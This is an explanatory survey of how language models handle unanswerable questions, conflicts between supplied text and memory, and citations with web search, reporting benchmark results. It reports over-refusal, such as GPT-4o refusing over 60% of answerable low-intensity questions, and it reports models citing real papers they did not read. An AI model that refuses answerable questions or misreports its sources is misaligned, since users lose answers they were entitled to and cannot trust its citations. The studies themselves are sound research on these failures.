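A text can fail to support an answer in ways other than leaving it out. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) took questions that models could answer and damaged either the question or the passage in one of six ways. The examples below apply these categories to the museum.

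| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The passage describes two harbour museums, and the question asks about "the museum". |
| Contradiction | The passage gives both 1987 and 1992 as the opening year. |
| Missing information | The question asks for the architect, whom the passage does not name. |
| False premise | The passage states that the museum has only one site, and the question asks when the Lisbon branch opened. |
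| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for average yearly attendance, and the passage gives figures for two days. |
| No factual answer | The question asks whether the museum is more beautiful than its neighbour. |

Each defect comes in three intensities. The model should still answer at low intensity, where a competent reader could resolve the problem, but refuse at medium and high intensity. The researchers wrote 176 instructions for introducing the defects, about ten for each combination of defect and intensity. One instruction is to remove a distinguishing name. For example, "When did the East India Company take control of India?" becomes "When did the company take control of India?", and the passage gains a sentence about the Dutch East India Company.

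Four language models made the alterations, and a case entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. This produced 1,600 cases with one document and 1,506 with several, each set based on 100 original questions. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample of the first set and 88.3% of the second.

#### Detecting a defect and naming it

The tested models had to give either an answer or a code for the type of defect. A refusal counted as correct only if the code was right, so refusal accuracy measures both whether a model detects a defect and whether it identifies the type. Among more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Some failures were refusals with the wrong code, so the models answered fewer of the defective questions than these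 figures might suggest.

With one document, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it named the right defect only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those were low-intensity cases, which contained a small, deliberate defect, and GPT-4o had answered the original versions correctly. The 60% figure therefore shows that small defects easily trigger refusals, not that GPT-4o refuses most ordinary questions.

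Models that less often answered when they should have refused tended to refuse more of the questions they could have answered (the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78 in tests with one document). Models also overused the code for missing information, especially when the correct code was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. Recognizing when to refuse matters most for preventing made-up answers, but the user needs the reason to know what to do next, such as rephrasing an ambiguous question or finding another document.

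Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem. Refusal accuracy tripled from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the 70-billion-parameter one, but it stayed below 17% in every size of Qwen 1.5. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy by less than one point.

### Have newer models improved?

Muhamed and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. *DeclineCraft*, from October 2026, tests newer ones as well, with questions about the video game Minecraft. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern items that the game's wiki first documented after March 2025, while the retrieval system can search only older pages. Models are also allowed to use what they learned in training, but they should still abstain on these questions because neither source has the answer. Another 700 questions can be answered from the older pages.

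The table shows results for some of the 27 models. The false abstention rates are calculated from the published share of answerable questions each model attempted.

| Model | Correct abstention, no text | Correct abstention, five passages | False abstention, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 2.6% |
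| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, did well on both counts, but the Qwen3.5 models from the same year did not. Across all 27 models, correct abstention was not significantly associated with release date or, among the open models, with size. The selection includes smaller commercial models such as GPT-5 mini but not the companies' largest ones.

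In *DeclineCraft*, retrieved text raised average correct abstention over all models and settings from 17.1% to 56.4%, which seems to contradict Joren and colleagues. The results probably differ because the models behaved differently without text. In their study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro already abstained on most of the time-sensitive questions, so added text could hardly raise the rate. The models in *DeclineCraft* mostly guessed without text, and the passages could show them that the answer was missing. For example, when asked about copper horse armor, Gemma 4 31B replied that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions.

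Models correctly abstained less often when they retrieved more text. When they could request up to two more rounds of search, average correct abstention dropped to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In a smaller comparison of 11 models, retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. In one example that suggests why, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature, but after more searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

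Some low scores come from models denying that the item exists rather than inventing details about it. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next models often did this, and *DeclineCraft* counts it as a failure because the models could not know. The rule is strict, since the prompt did not warn them that the game might have newer items. But a denial can lead to a false answer. An older model, Qwen3 32B, said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and "would provide **0** armor points", when it actually provides four.

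### Telling a model to abstain

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to answer in such cases. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then tested each on 300 cases with sufficient evidence and 300 without.

| Model | Insufficient evidence: answered anyway | Sufficient evidence: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
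| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Even the best of these models answered two-fifths of the questions it should have declined. An instruction to abstain also offers little protection against a passage that contains a wrong answer, because such a passage looks sufficient. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) found that three small models reliably followed this instruction when evidence was missing, but answered 41.6% of questions when the researcher had edited a passage to support a false answer.

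### Adding a separate check

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines an instruction with a gate, a program that can block the model's answer. The gate computes three scores between 0 and 1. *A* is the agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* is the overlap between answers to the original question and a rephrased one, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The support deficit is:

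> *S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

The system abstains if *S* is above 0.55. The composite design abstains if either the model or the gate does. Hintsanen tested it on 50 questions in five groups of ten. One group was answerable, and each of the others had a different problem: no answer in the context, conflicting sources, related text without the answer, or a prompt demanding a confident reply. The table converts the published percentages to counts, listed in the order GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo.

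| Method | Errors out of 50 | False abstentions out of 10 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 / 19 / 25 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Instruction | 0 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| Gate | 9 / 10 / 12 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Both | 0 / 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 0 |

The gate did badly when sources conflicted, because a model that picks one source and sticks to it gets high scores for consistency and for overlap with the text. The lowest scores Hintsanen reports for such cases are *A* = 0.67, *P* = 0.46 and *C* = 0.26, which give an *S* of 0.54, so the answer passes.

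Hintsanen concludes that the instruction and the gate complement each other, but adding the gate to the instruction prevented only one error in 150 trials. The stronger evidence for the gate comes from a second test of 100 questions with no context. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain only 62 times, and the gate blocked all of its answers. However, *C* is automatically zero without context, which pushes the gate towards abstaining. The test also counted every answer as an error, even if it was true.

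Chen and colleagues check the evidence before the model answers. Their program, RINSE, adds up three scores for whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that processes the passages together classifies them as sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time on average over six datasets, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model prompted to judge sufficiency. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question. The developer must still choose a cut-off score below which the model abstains, and a stricter cut-off will prevent more errors but cause more false abstentions.

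A system can also search again when the text lacks the answer. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a sufficiency checker identifies missing information, such as a patient's allergies, and the system then searches for it. Google reports 90.1% accuracy on questions that need several facts, but that test measures success when the answer can be found. In *DeclineCraft*, abstention fell with repeated search, which shows the risk of searching again when the answer isn't available, although the two systems judge the evidence differently.

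### Training and false abstention

Adding "I don't know" to the training answers can fail to make a model abstain more often. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient context with "I don't know". On new questions, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

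Preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and rewards the better one, has had more effect. In RefusalBench, it raised refusal accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning at every size of OLMo-2, and by a factor of 3.4 at 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on answerable questions also improved at every size except 7 billion. Even so, the largest model reached only 19.3% refusal accuracy. In DeclineCraft, preference training raised correct abstention from 35.7% in the original 3-billion-parameter model to 89.3% in Trust-Align 3B, but the trained model also declined 56.4% of the answerable questions.

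Chen and colleagues argue that rewards based on whether answers are correct, like the abstention rewards used in general training, teach a model to judge what it knows rather than what the passages support. For example, a model asked who designed a building can earn such a reward by recalling the right architect, even if the passage doesn't name one.

Untuned models can also abstain too readily when given a text. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant, compared models with and without five retrieved abstracts. Qwen3.6 abstained on 74.9% of questions with the abstracts and 22.6% without them, and Qwen3.8 on 49.8% and 4.0%. Both scored worse with the abstracts because, when retrieval missed the relevant document, they abstained instead of using what they had learned in training. Those abstentions are correct if the operator wants only answers that the text supports. Many are false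 abstentions if the goal is as many true answers as possible, and an instruction that lets the model use what it learned in training would then suit the task better.

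## What does a model do when the supplied text contradicts what it learned?

When a passage contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, the model can err by ignoring a correct passage or by repeating a false one. Spain took the men's football world title from Argentina in the 2026 final, but a model trained before that match may still answer "Argentina" after receiving a report of it. Conversely, a model that would have answered "Warsaw" without a passage may answer "London" if the passage gives London as the capital of Poland. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses both examples. Making a model rely more on the passage helps with the first problem but worsens the second.

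### ClashEval and FaithEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested for both failures in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They asked each question without the document, then with the original and altered versions. To alter the documents, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, fictitious or absurd ones, such as "Blob Lawnface" for "Bob Green".

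| Model | False document: kept its own right answer | False document: repeated the error | True document: gave up its own wrong answer for the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

In ClashEval, these models accepted false documents much more often than they rejected true ones. Trusting documents was still a sensible default, since the correct document raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1%. ClashEval contains far more false documents than most real collections, so its error rates don't apply to everyday use.

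*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models answer from a supplied passage even when it is false. GPT-4o wrote passages supporting wrong answers to about 1,000 grade-school science questions. One passage claims that wood is magnetic. When asked why a tree branch floats on water, the model should choose "wood is magnetic" over "wood is buoyant", because the prompt tells it to use only the passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People gave the passage's answer 95% of the time on a subset of the questions.

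A model that always repeated the document would score perfectly on this task, but would fail every ClashEval question on which its own answer was right and the document was wrong. A model could do well on both only by responding to the difference in instructions, since ClashEval's standard prompt instructs the model to use the document but doesn't forbid other knowledge.

### Results for newer models

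Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five newer models a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then a question about it. In a second test, each model first answered without the sentence, then received it as a new source that disagreed. In a third, on 100 of the 450 questions, each model was instructed to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model gave the false answer. The last column and some figures in the first are calculated from results for more and less famous subjects.

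| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 41% |

Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. The questions they got wrong don't explain the high rates in the first column. In a variant where the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer back to it, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

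Open models from 2026 still often fail to give the answer stated in a passage when that answer is false. To test faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues gave a model credit for a question only if it both answered correctly when the passage was sufficient and abstained when the key information was missing. When they changed the facts in the passages, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 70.7% to 34.8%, and Qwen3.6 27B's, with reasoning off, fell from 67.4% to 36.9%. The models still chose between answering and abstaining almost as well as before, so most of the drop came from wrong answers. Many of these answers were probably memorized, but the published scores don't separate memorized answers from other errors.

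These two studies may differ partly because their false texts took different forms. Jeripity Venkata describes a similar disagreement in earlier work. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, and models kept their memorized answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A passage with one replaced name may still contain details that fit the original name.

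### What affects the outcome?

#### The size of the error

ClashEval found that models were less likely to accept a document's value the further it was from their own answer. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg and rejected one that gave 300 mg. The trend holds only on average, since GPT-4o also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its own answer than 45 mg is.

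Plausibility also matters when the answer isn't a number. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave open models competing explanations for the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model that attributes the grooves to an asteroid impact is more likely to accept a passage that gives the gravity of Mars as the cause than one that gives a dance party.

However, a model may still rely on an implausible claim if it comes as a research report. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in 203 questions about clinical trials, and in the trial reports, with a made-up word, another medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models mostly reached the same conclusions as for the real treatments. One model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's rate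 of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average.

These questions asked what the given studies showed, so a conclusion that matched the studies was arguably correct. The more serious failure was that the models rarely warned the reader about problems with the evidence.

#### The model's confidence

Models also keep their own answers more often when they are confident in them. In ClashEval, when a model's original answer was ten points more probable, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. In Jeripity Venkata's second test, Claude switched to the false answer on 95.3% of questions about the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, but on 71.7% for the third with the most. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found the same pattern, with models accepting false capitals less often than false Olympic winners.

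*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports that models resisted the supplied text more when the fact was changeable, and that changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. This result is more troubling because an up-to-date document is most useful for changeable facts. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but those questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

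ClashEval uses confidence to choose between the model's answers with and without the document. The method converts each answer's average token probability to a percentile and keeps the answer that ranks higher. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of cases in which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

#### The wording

Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's tests. When told to use only the document, every model gave the document's answer on at least 91% of questions, compared with as little as 5% when told to use its own knowledge. The two open models, DeepSeek and Llama, followed the instruction to use their own knowledge much less reliably.

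A prompt's wording can affect whether a model follows the supplied text, even when it doesn't mention where the answer should come from. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models a false statement about a country's capital, then either asked for the capital or had the model complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". For Qwen3-14B, switching between these prompts changed how often it gave the memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the false statement with a coherent passage that supported it made all 31 models more likely to follow the text. Larger models relied more on memorized answers, while chat training reduced this reliance in Qwen3 models but increased it in Ministral-3 Instruct models. Results from one prompt may therefore not show how a model handles conflicts in general.

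### When a correction is an error

Suppose a student writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, and a teacher asks a model to summarize the essay. If the model silently corrects this and calls Confucius a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, the teacher won't see the mistake. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, call this a harmful factuality hallucination, meaning output that is true but unfaithful to its source.

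One study took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names and other key terms in two ways. The "soft" method added random noise to a term's numerical representation, then chose the nearest word in a vocabulary. In the "hard" method, GPT-4o picked a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. Eight models then summarized the altered texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. A program counted an output as a harmful correction if it contained the original term but not the substitute.

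The published rates for summaries are low because the summaries left out most of the altered terms. The table also gives corrections as a share of the terms the summaries mentioned in either form, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Soft: share of all altered terms | Soft: share of those mentioned | Hard: share of all altered terms | Hard: share of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
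| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more altered terms, which holds for GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o mini and among the Llama models. They also describe reasoning models as more robust, but o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest correction rate in summaries. The other reasoning model, o1, made the fewest corrections when rephrasing, at under 1% of altered terms with either method, while GPT-4o corrected 10.5% of the soft substitutes.

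In the question-answering test, models read the altered text and then chose between the original term and the substitute. With hard substitutes, GPT-4.1 chose the substitute 63.7% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B chose it 83.3% of the time.

GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of soft substitutes in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% in the last. Part of this gap seems to arise because summaries mention far more from the start of a text. Among the terms mentioned, the rates were 41% and 21%, a much smaller relative difference.

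Some corrections may not come from what the model learned in training. The noise sometimes replaces a name of several words with a single odd word, which a model could treat as a typing error. One description of the data also suggests that the researchers altered only the first appearance of a repeated term, so a model could have copied the original from later in the text. When they excluded repeated terms, GPT-4o's correction rate for hard substitutes in the first quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7% of all altered terms, or from 11% to 7% of those mentioned.

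They instructed models to use only the given text and no internal knowledge, which roughly halved the rate in summaries by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with soft substitutes. They suggest testing reinforcement learning and changes to decoding next.

The study also counts outputs that contain both terms. One source text gives Kilimanjaro as the world's highest mountain, and the model writes that Everest, "not Kilimanjaro", is the highest. Li and colleagues also see this as putting accuracy before fidelity, but it is less misleading than a silent correction because the reader can see that the two claims differ.

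### Follow the text, follow the truth, or report the conflict?

A grounded system could always follow the text, always follow what the model learned in training, or always report both. None of these policies is best in every case. For example, if a leaflet misprints the maximum dose of olanzapine as 300 mg, a system that always follows the text will repeat the error.

| Text and question | Follow the text | Follow parametric knowledge | Report the conflict |
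|---|---|---|---|
| A contract requires 90 days' notice, though 30 is more common. How much notice must the tenant give? | 90 days, as agreed | 30 days, which is wrong | Useful only if the term may be unlawful or mistaken |
| A leaflet gives the maximum dose as 300 mg. How much can a patient take? | 300 mg, which is dangerous | GPT-4o's 20 mg, which is safer but differs from the reference | Best: quote the leaflet, warn of a likely misprint and advise asking a pharmacist |
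| In a novel, Napoleon wins at Waterloo. Who wins the battle in the book? | Napoleon, which is correct | Wellington, which is wrong | A distraction |

The case for following the supplied text is strongest when that text is a contract, because the contract itself determines what the parties agreed. A lawyer needs the exact wording even if it contains a mistake, since the parties may be arguing about that mistake. If a term seems to conflict with the law, a warning can help, but the model should still give the term as written. If two versions of the contract differ, the model should report both. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a legal language model, uses FaithEval partly to test whether models flag such contradictions between documents.

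A patient wants to know what dose is safe, and the leaflet is only evidence of that. But if the model replaces the leaflet's number with its own, the model may be wrong, and the patient won't know that the sources disagree. Mo and colleagues argue that current models put too much weight on faithfulness, though they don't propose a general rule for when it should give way to safety. Reporting the conflict is the best policy here, but it works only if the model detects the error. GPT-4o rejected 300 mg but accepted 45 mg, so it could miss a smaller misprint.

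When the supplied text is a novel, it determines what happens in its own story, and real history is irrelevant unless the reader asks about it. Some older models had trouble keeping to a fictional premise. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) asked models to write stories in which a false statement was true. One Mistral-based model instead mostly wrote stories in which the statement was false and a single character believed it.

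The type of document doesn't determine whether the model should follow it either. The model should not repeat the novel's answer, "Napoleon", when a user asks who won the real Battle of Waterloo and a search returns the novel, but it should answer "300 mg" when a proofreader asks what dose the leaflet prints.

A single score can't evaluate all these cases. A faithfulness score would give full marks to an answer that repeats the dangerous dose, while a score based on real-world facts would penalize the right answer about the novel. Rewarding every reported conflict would favour a system that corrects the novel's history when asked only about its plot. Averaging the scores would hide which kind of mistake a system makes. Improving one score can also lower another. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, found that methods for making models more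 factual can make them overconfident in their parametric knowledge and less faithful to the supplied text.

A better test would specify, for each question, what the model should rely on the text for. Sun and colleagues do something similar by separately scoring tasks that call for the passage's answer, the model's own answer, or both with an explanation of the conflict. A developer can give the same kind of rule in the prompt, and the large effect of instructions suggests that leading models would mostly follow it.

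Reporting a conflict is harder because the model must first detect it. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes a method that finds individual facts on which the retrieved text and the model's knowledge disagree, then has the model reason about them before it answers. Telling a model to look for conflicts can work well when both answers are in the context. For example, in FaithEval, one document gave the name of the tiger in *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and another gave it as William Shakespeare. When told to reply "conflict" in such cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 94.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.2%. But the same instruction lowered their accuracy on passages with no conflict, from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

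## Do web search and citations prevent invented sources and details?

A chatbot with web search finds its own context and usually cites the pages it used so that readers can check them. The cited source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. For example, a model asked about the Orvale Harbour Museum, a museum invented for this example, might name Henrik Vaal as the architect and cite a nonexistent history of harbour buildings. Or it might cite the museum's real website, which doesn't mention an architect.

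Search should reduce invented sources more than invented details. A search tool returns pages that exist, and the model only has to copy their titles and addresses, but it can still write a sentence that the cited page doesn't support. Invented details are also harder for a reader to notice because the link works and the title looks right. Only someone who reads the source will find that the detail is missing.

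### How *HALLUHARD* checks citations

Fan and colleagues designed their benchmark of February 2026 to detect both errors. It has 950 opening questions, which experts reviewed:

- **Law (250).** Most come from an earlier test of legal research tools, and 50 are modelled on past California bar exams. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. The night before, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Can the witness testify to this?
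- **Research (250).** The questions draw on the abstracts of papers from 2023 or earlier, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000.
- **Medicine (250).** These are exam-style questions based on published treatment guidelines.
- **Coding (200).** One asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that perform a particular networking task.

The test then works as follows:

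1. The model answers the opening question, under an instruction to cite a source for its factual claims.
2. A second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns.
3. A program extracts individual claims from each answer, along with their citations, and samples five.
4. A judge model searches for the cited source, opens web pages and PDFs in full, and selects the passages most relevant to the claim.
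5. The judge decides whether the source exists with the details given, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination.

The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, which gives up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject. Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge checks coding answers as a whole. An answer fails if it installs or imports a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or gives a real function an option it does not have.

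These rates measure how often a cited source does not support the statement it is attached to. A true statement with the wrong citation also counts as a failure, so they are not rates of false statements.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was genuine and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. The judge's decisions about support are therefore less certain, and small differences between models on that measure mean little.

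### What search changed

Without search, every model had an average rate of at least 53.8%, and the worst, GPT-5-nano, reached 85.1%. Fan and colleagues also tested two models with search. The table gives the share of claims that failed or, for coding, the share of answers that failed. GPT-5.2-thinking is GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
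|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT's by more than a quarter. Most of the improvement came in research and medicine, where both models had done worst without it.

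The rate rose with search in two cases, GPT in law and Claude in coding, so search brought no measurable benefit there. Neither rise is convincing evidence that search does harm, because differences of two or three points could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. Even without search, GPT-5.2's rate in law varied with no clear trend, from 28.8% at low reasoning effort to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

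The rates without search also depend on whether the model is required to cite sources. A model that must cite a source for every claim but can't look anything up has to recall each reference from its parameters. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more on short questions than in these long answers.

#### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported failed references and unsupported content separately. Search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a failed reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT, failed references dropped from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%.

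These figures overlap because a claim that cites a nonexistent source also counts as unsupported. Subtracting the rate of claims with nonexistent sources from the overall rate of unsupported claims leaves the rate of claims whose source exists but does not support them. The next table uses this subtraction, so each claim is counted in exactly one column.

| Model | Source missing or its details wrong | Genuine source, claim unsupported | Genuine source, claim supported |
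|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but its effect on the second error, misreporting real sources, differed greatly between them. GPT made this error in almost as large a share of its claims as before. With search on, when a GPT citation led to the right paper, the paper supported the claim only about half the time, compared with about three quarters of the time for Claude.

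Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model could therefore find a paper's title and perhaps its summary, cite it correctly, and fill in the methods or results without having read them. Second, GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open and read. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from its choice of sources rather than from greater care in reporting them. A scientist who needs the original paper might not consider an encyclopedia page an improvement.

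The same pattern appears in code, where models invented functions, or options for functions, more often than packages. Fan and colleagues suggest that both happen because paper titles and function names appear all over the web, while the details of what a paper contains or how a function behaves appear mainly in full source texts. If so, a model learns a paper's title well enough to cite it but doesn't learn enough of its contents to describe them.

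#### How far the rates generalize

Fan and colleagues chose subjects where obscure details matter, because easier tests no longer separate the best models. GPT-5-thinking with search is 95.1% accurate on SimpleQA's short questions. On LongFact, which tests long answers on well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family have a hallucination rate of about 1% even without browsing. A model with a 30% rate on *HALLUHARD* could therefore have a much lower rate in ordinary use.

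The comparison of search and no search is also narrow. It covers two models, both from 2025. Google's search service returned links the judge could not open, and the open models had no built-in search. The rates are probably out of date, but the difference between finding a source and reporting it correctly is likely to last longer, at least where a model cites documents it has not opened.

### Errors that build up, and errors that do not

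In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. The model generates each answer with the earlier conversation in its context, including any false citations. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones.

Repetition can't explain the whole rise, because at least 80% of the incorrect references were not repeated. An error can also lead to new, different errors. If the first answer wrongly names Henrik Vaal as the museum's architect, the user may ask what else Vaal designed, a question whose false premise came from the model rather than the user. Follow-up questions may also be harder because they ask for finer detail, an effect the benchmark does not measure separately.

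In coding, the share of answers with an invented package or function fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations usually begin with a broad request to build something, then narrow to repairing one function or handling one unusual input. A narrow task gives the model fewer chances to invent something, so long conversations don't always make a model less reliable. Reliability seems to depend on whether the later turns require new facts or work on material already in the context.

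When using a chatbot for research, it is sensible to check the citations in its first answer before asking it about them, or to start a new conversation if one turns out to be false.

### Legal research tools

Law is a good place to look for these errors in practice because lawyers must cite authorities and their opponents have a reason to check them. Legal publishers sell research tools that apply RAG to collections of legal documents.

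The best-known test of these tools is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports its hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. Fan and colleagues took most of *HALLUHARD*'s legal questions from that study. On all of *HALLUHARD*'s legal questions, the two models with search had rates of 33.0% and 35.6%. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Magesh and colleagues counted answers, while Fan and colleagues counted claims within answers. If every answer contained five claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of answers would contain at least one error.

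The study showed that a collection of genuine legal documents does not by itself make answers reliable. It tested the tools when they were new, so it can't show how current versions perform. Its error rate on questions that researchers picked also can't show how many errors reach a court, since that depends on what lawyers ask and how carefully they check the answers.

### Court filings

In June 2023, the American judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is the best-known example of an invented source. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such court decisions, lists ten fabricated authorities for this case.

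Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began the database in April 2025. It held 116 cases from 12 countries by late May (Willison, 2025) and 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The count grew about twentyfold in 18 months, but much of that growth probably reflects a better search for cases, which Charlotin now finds through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

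The number of new cases has been falling this year:

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
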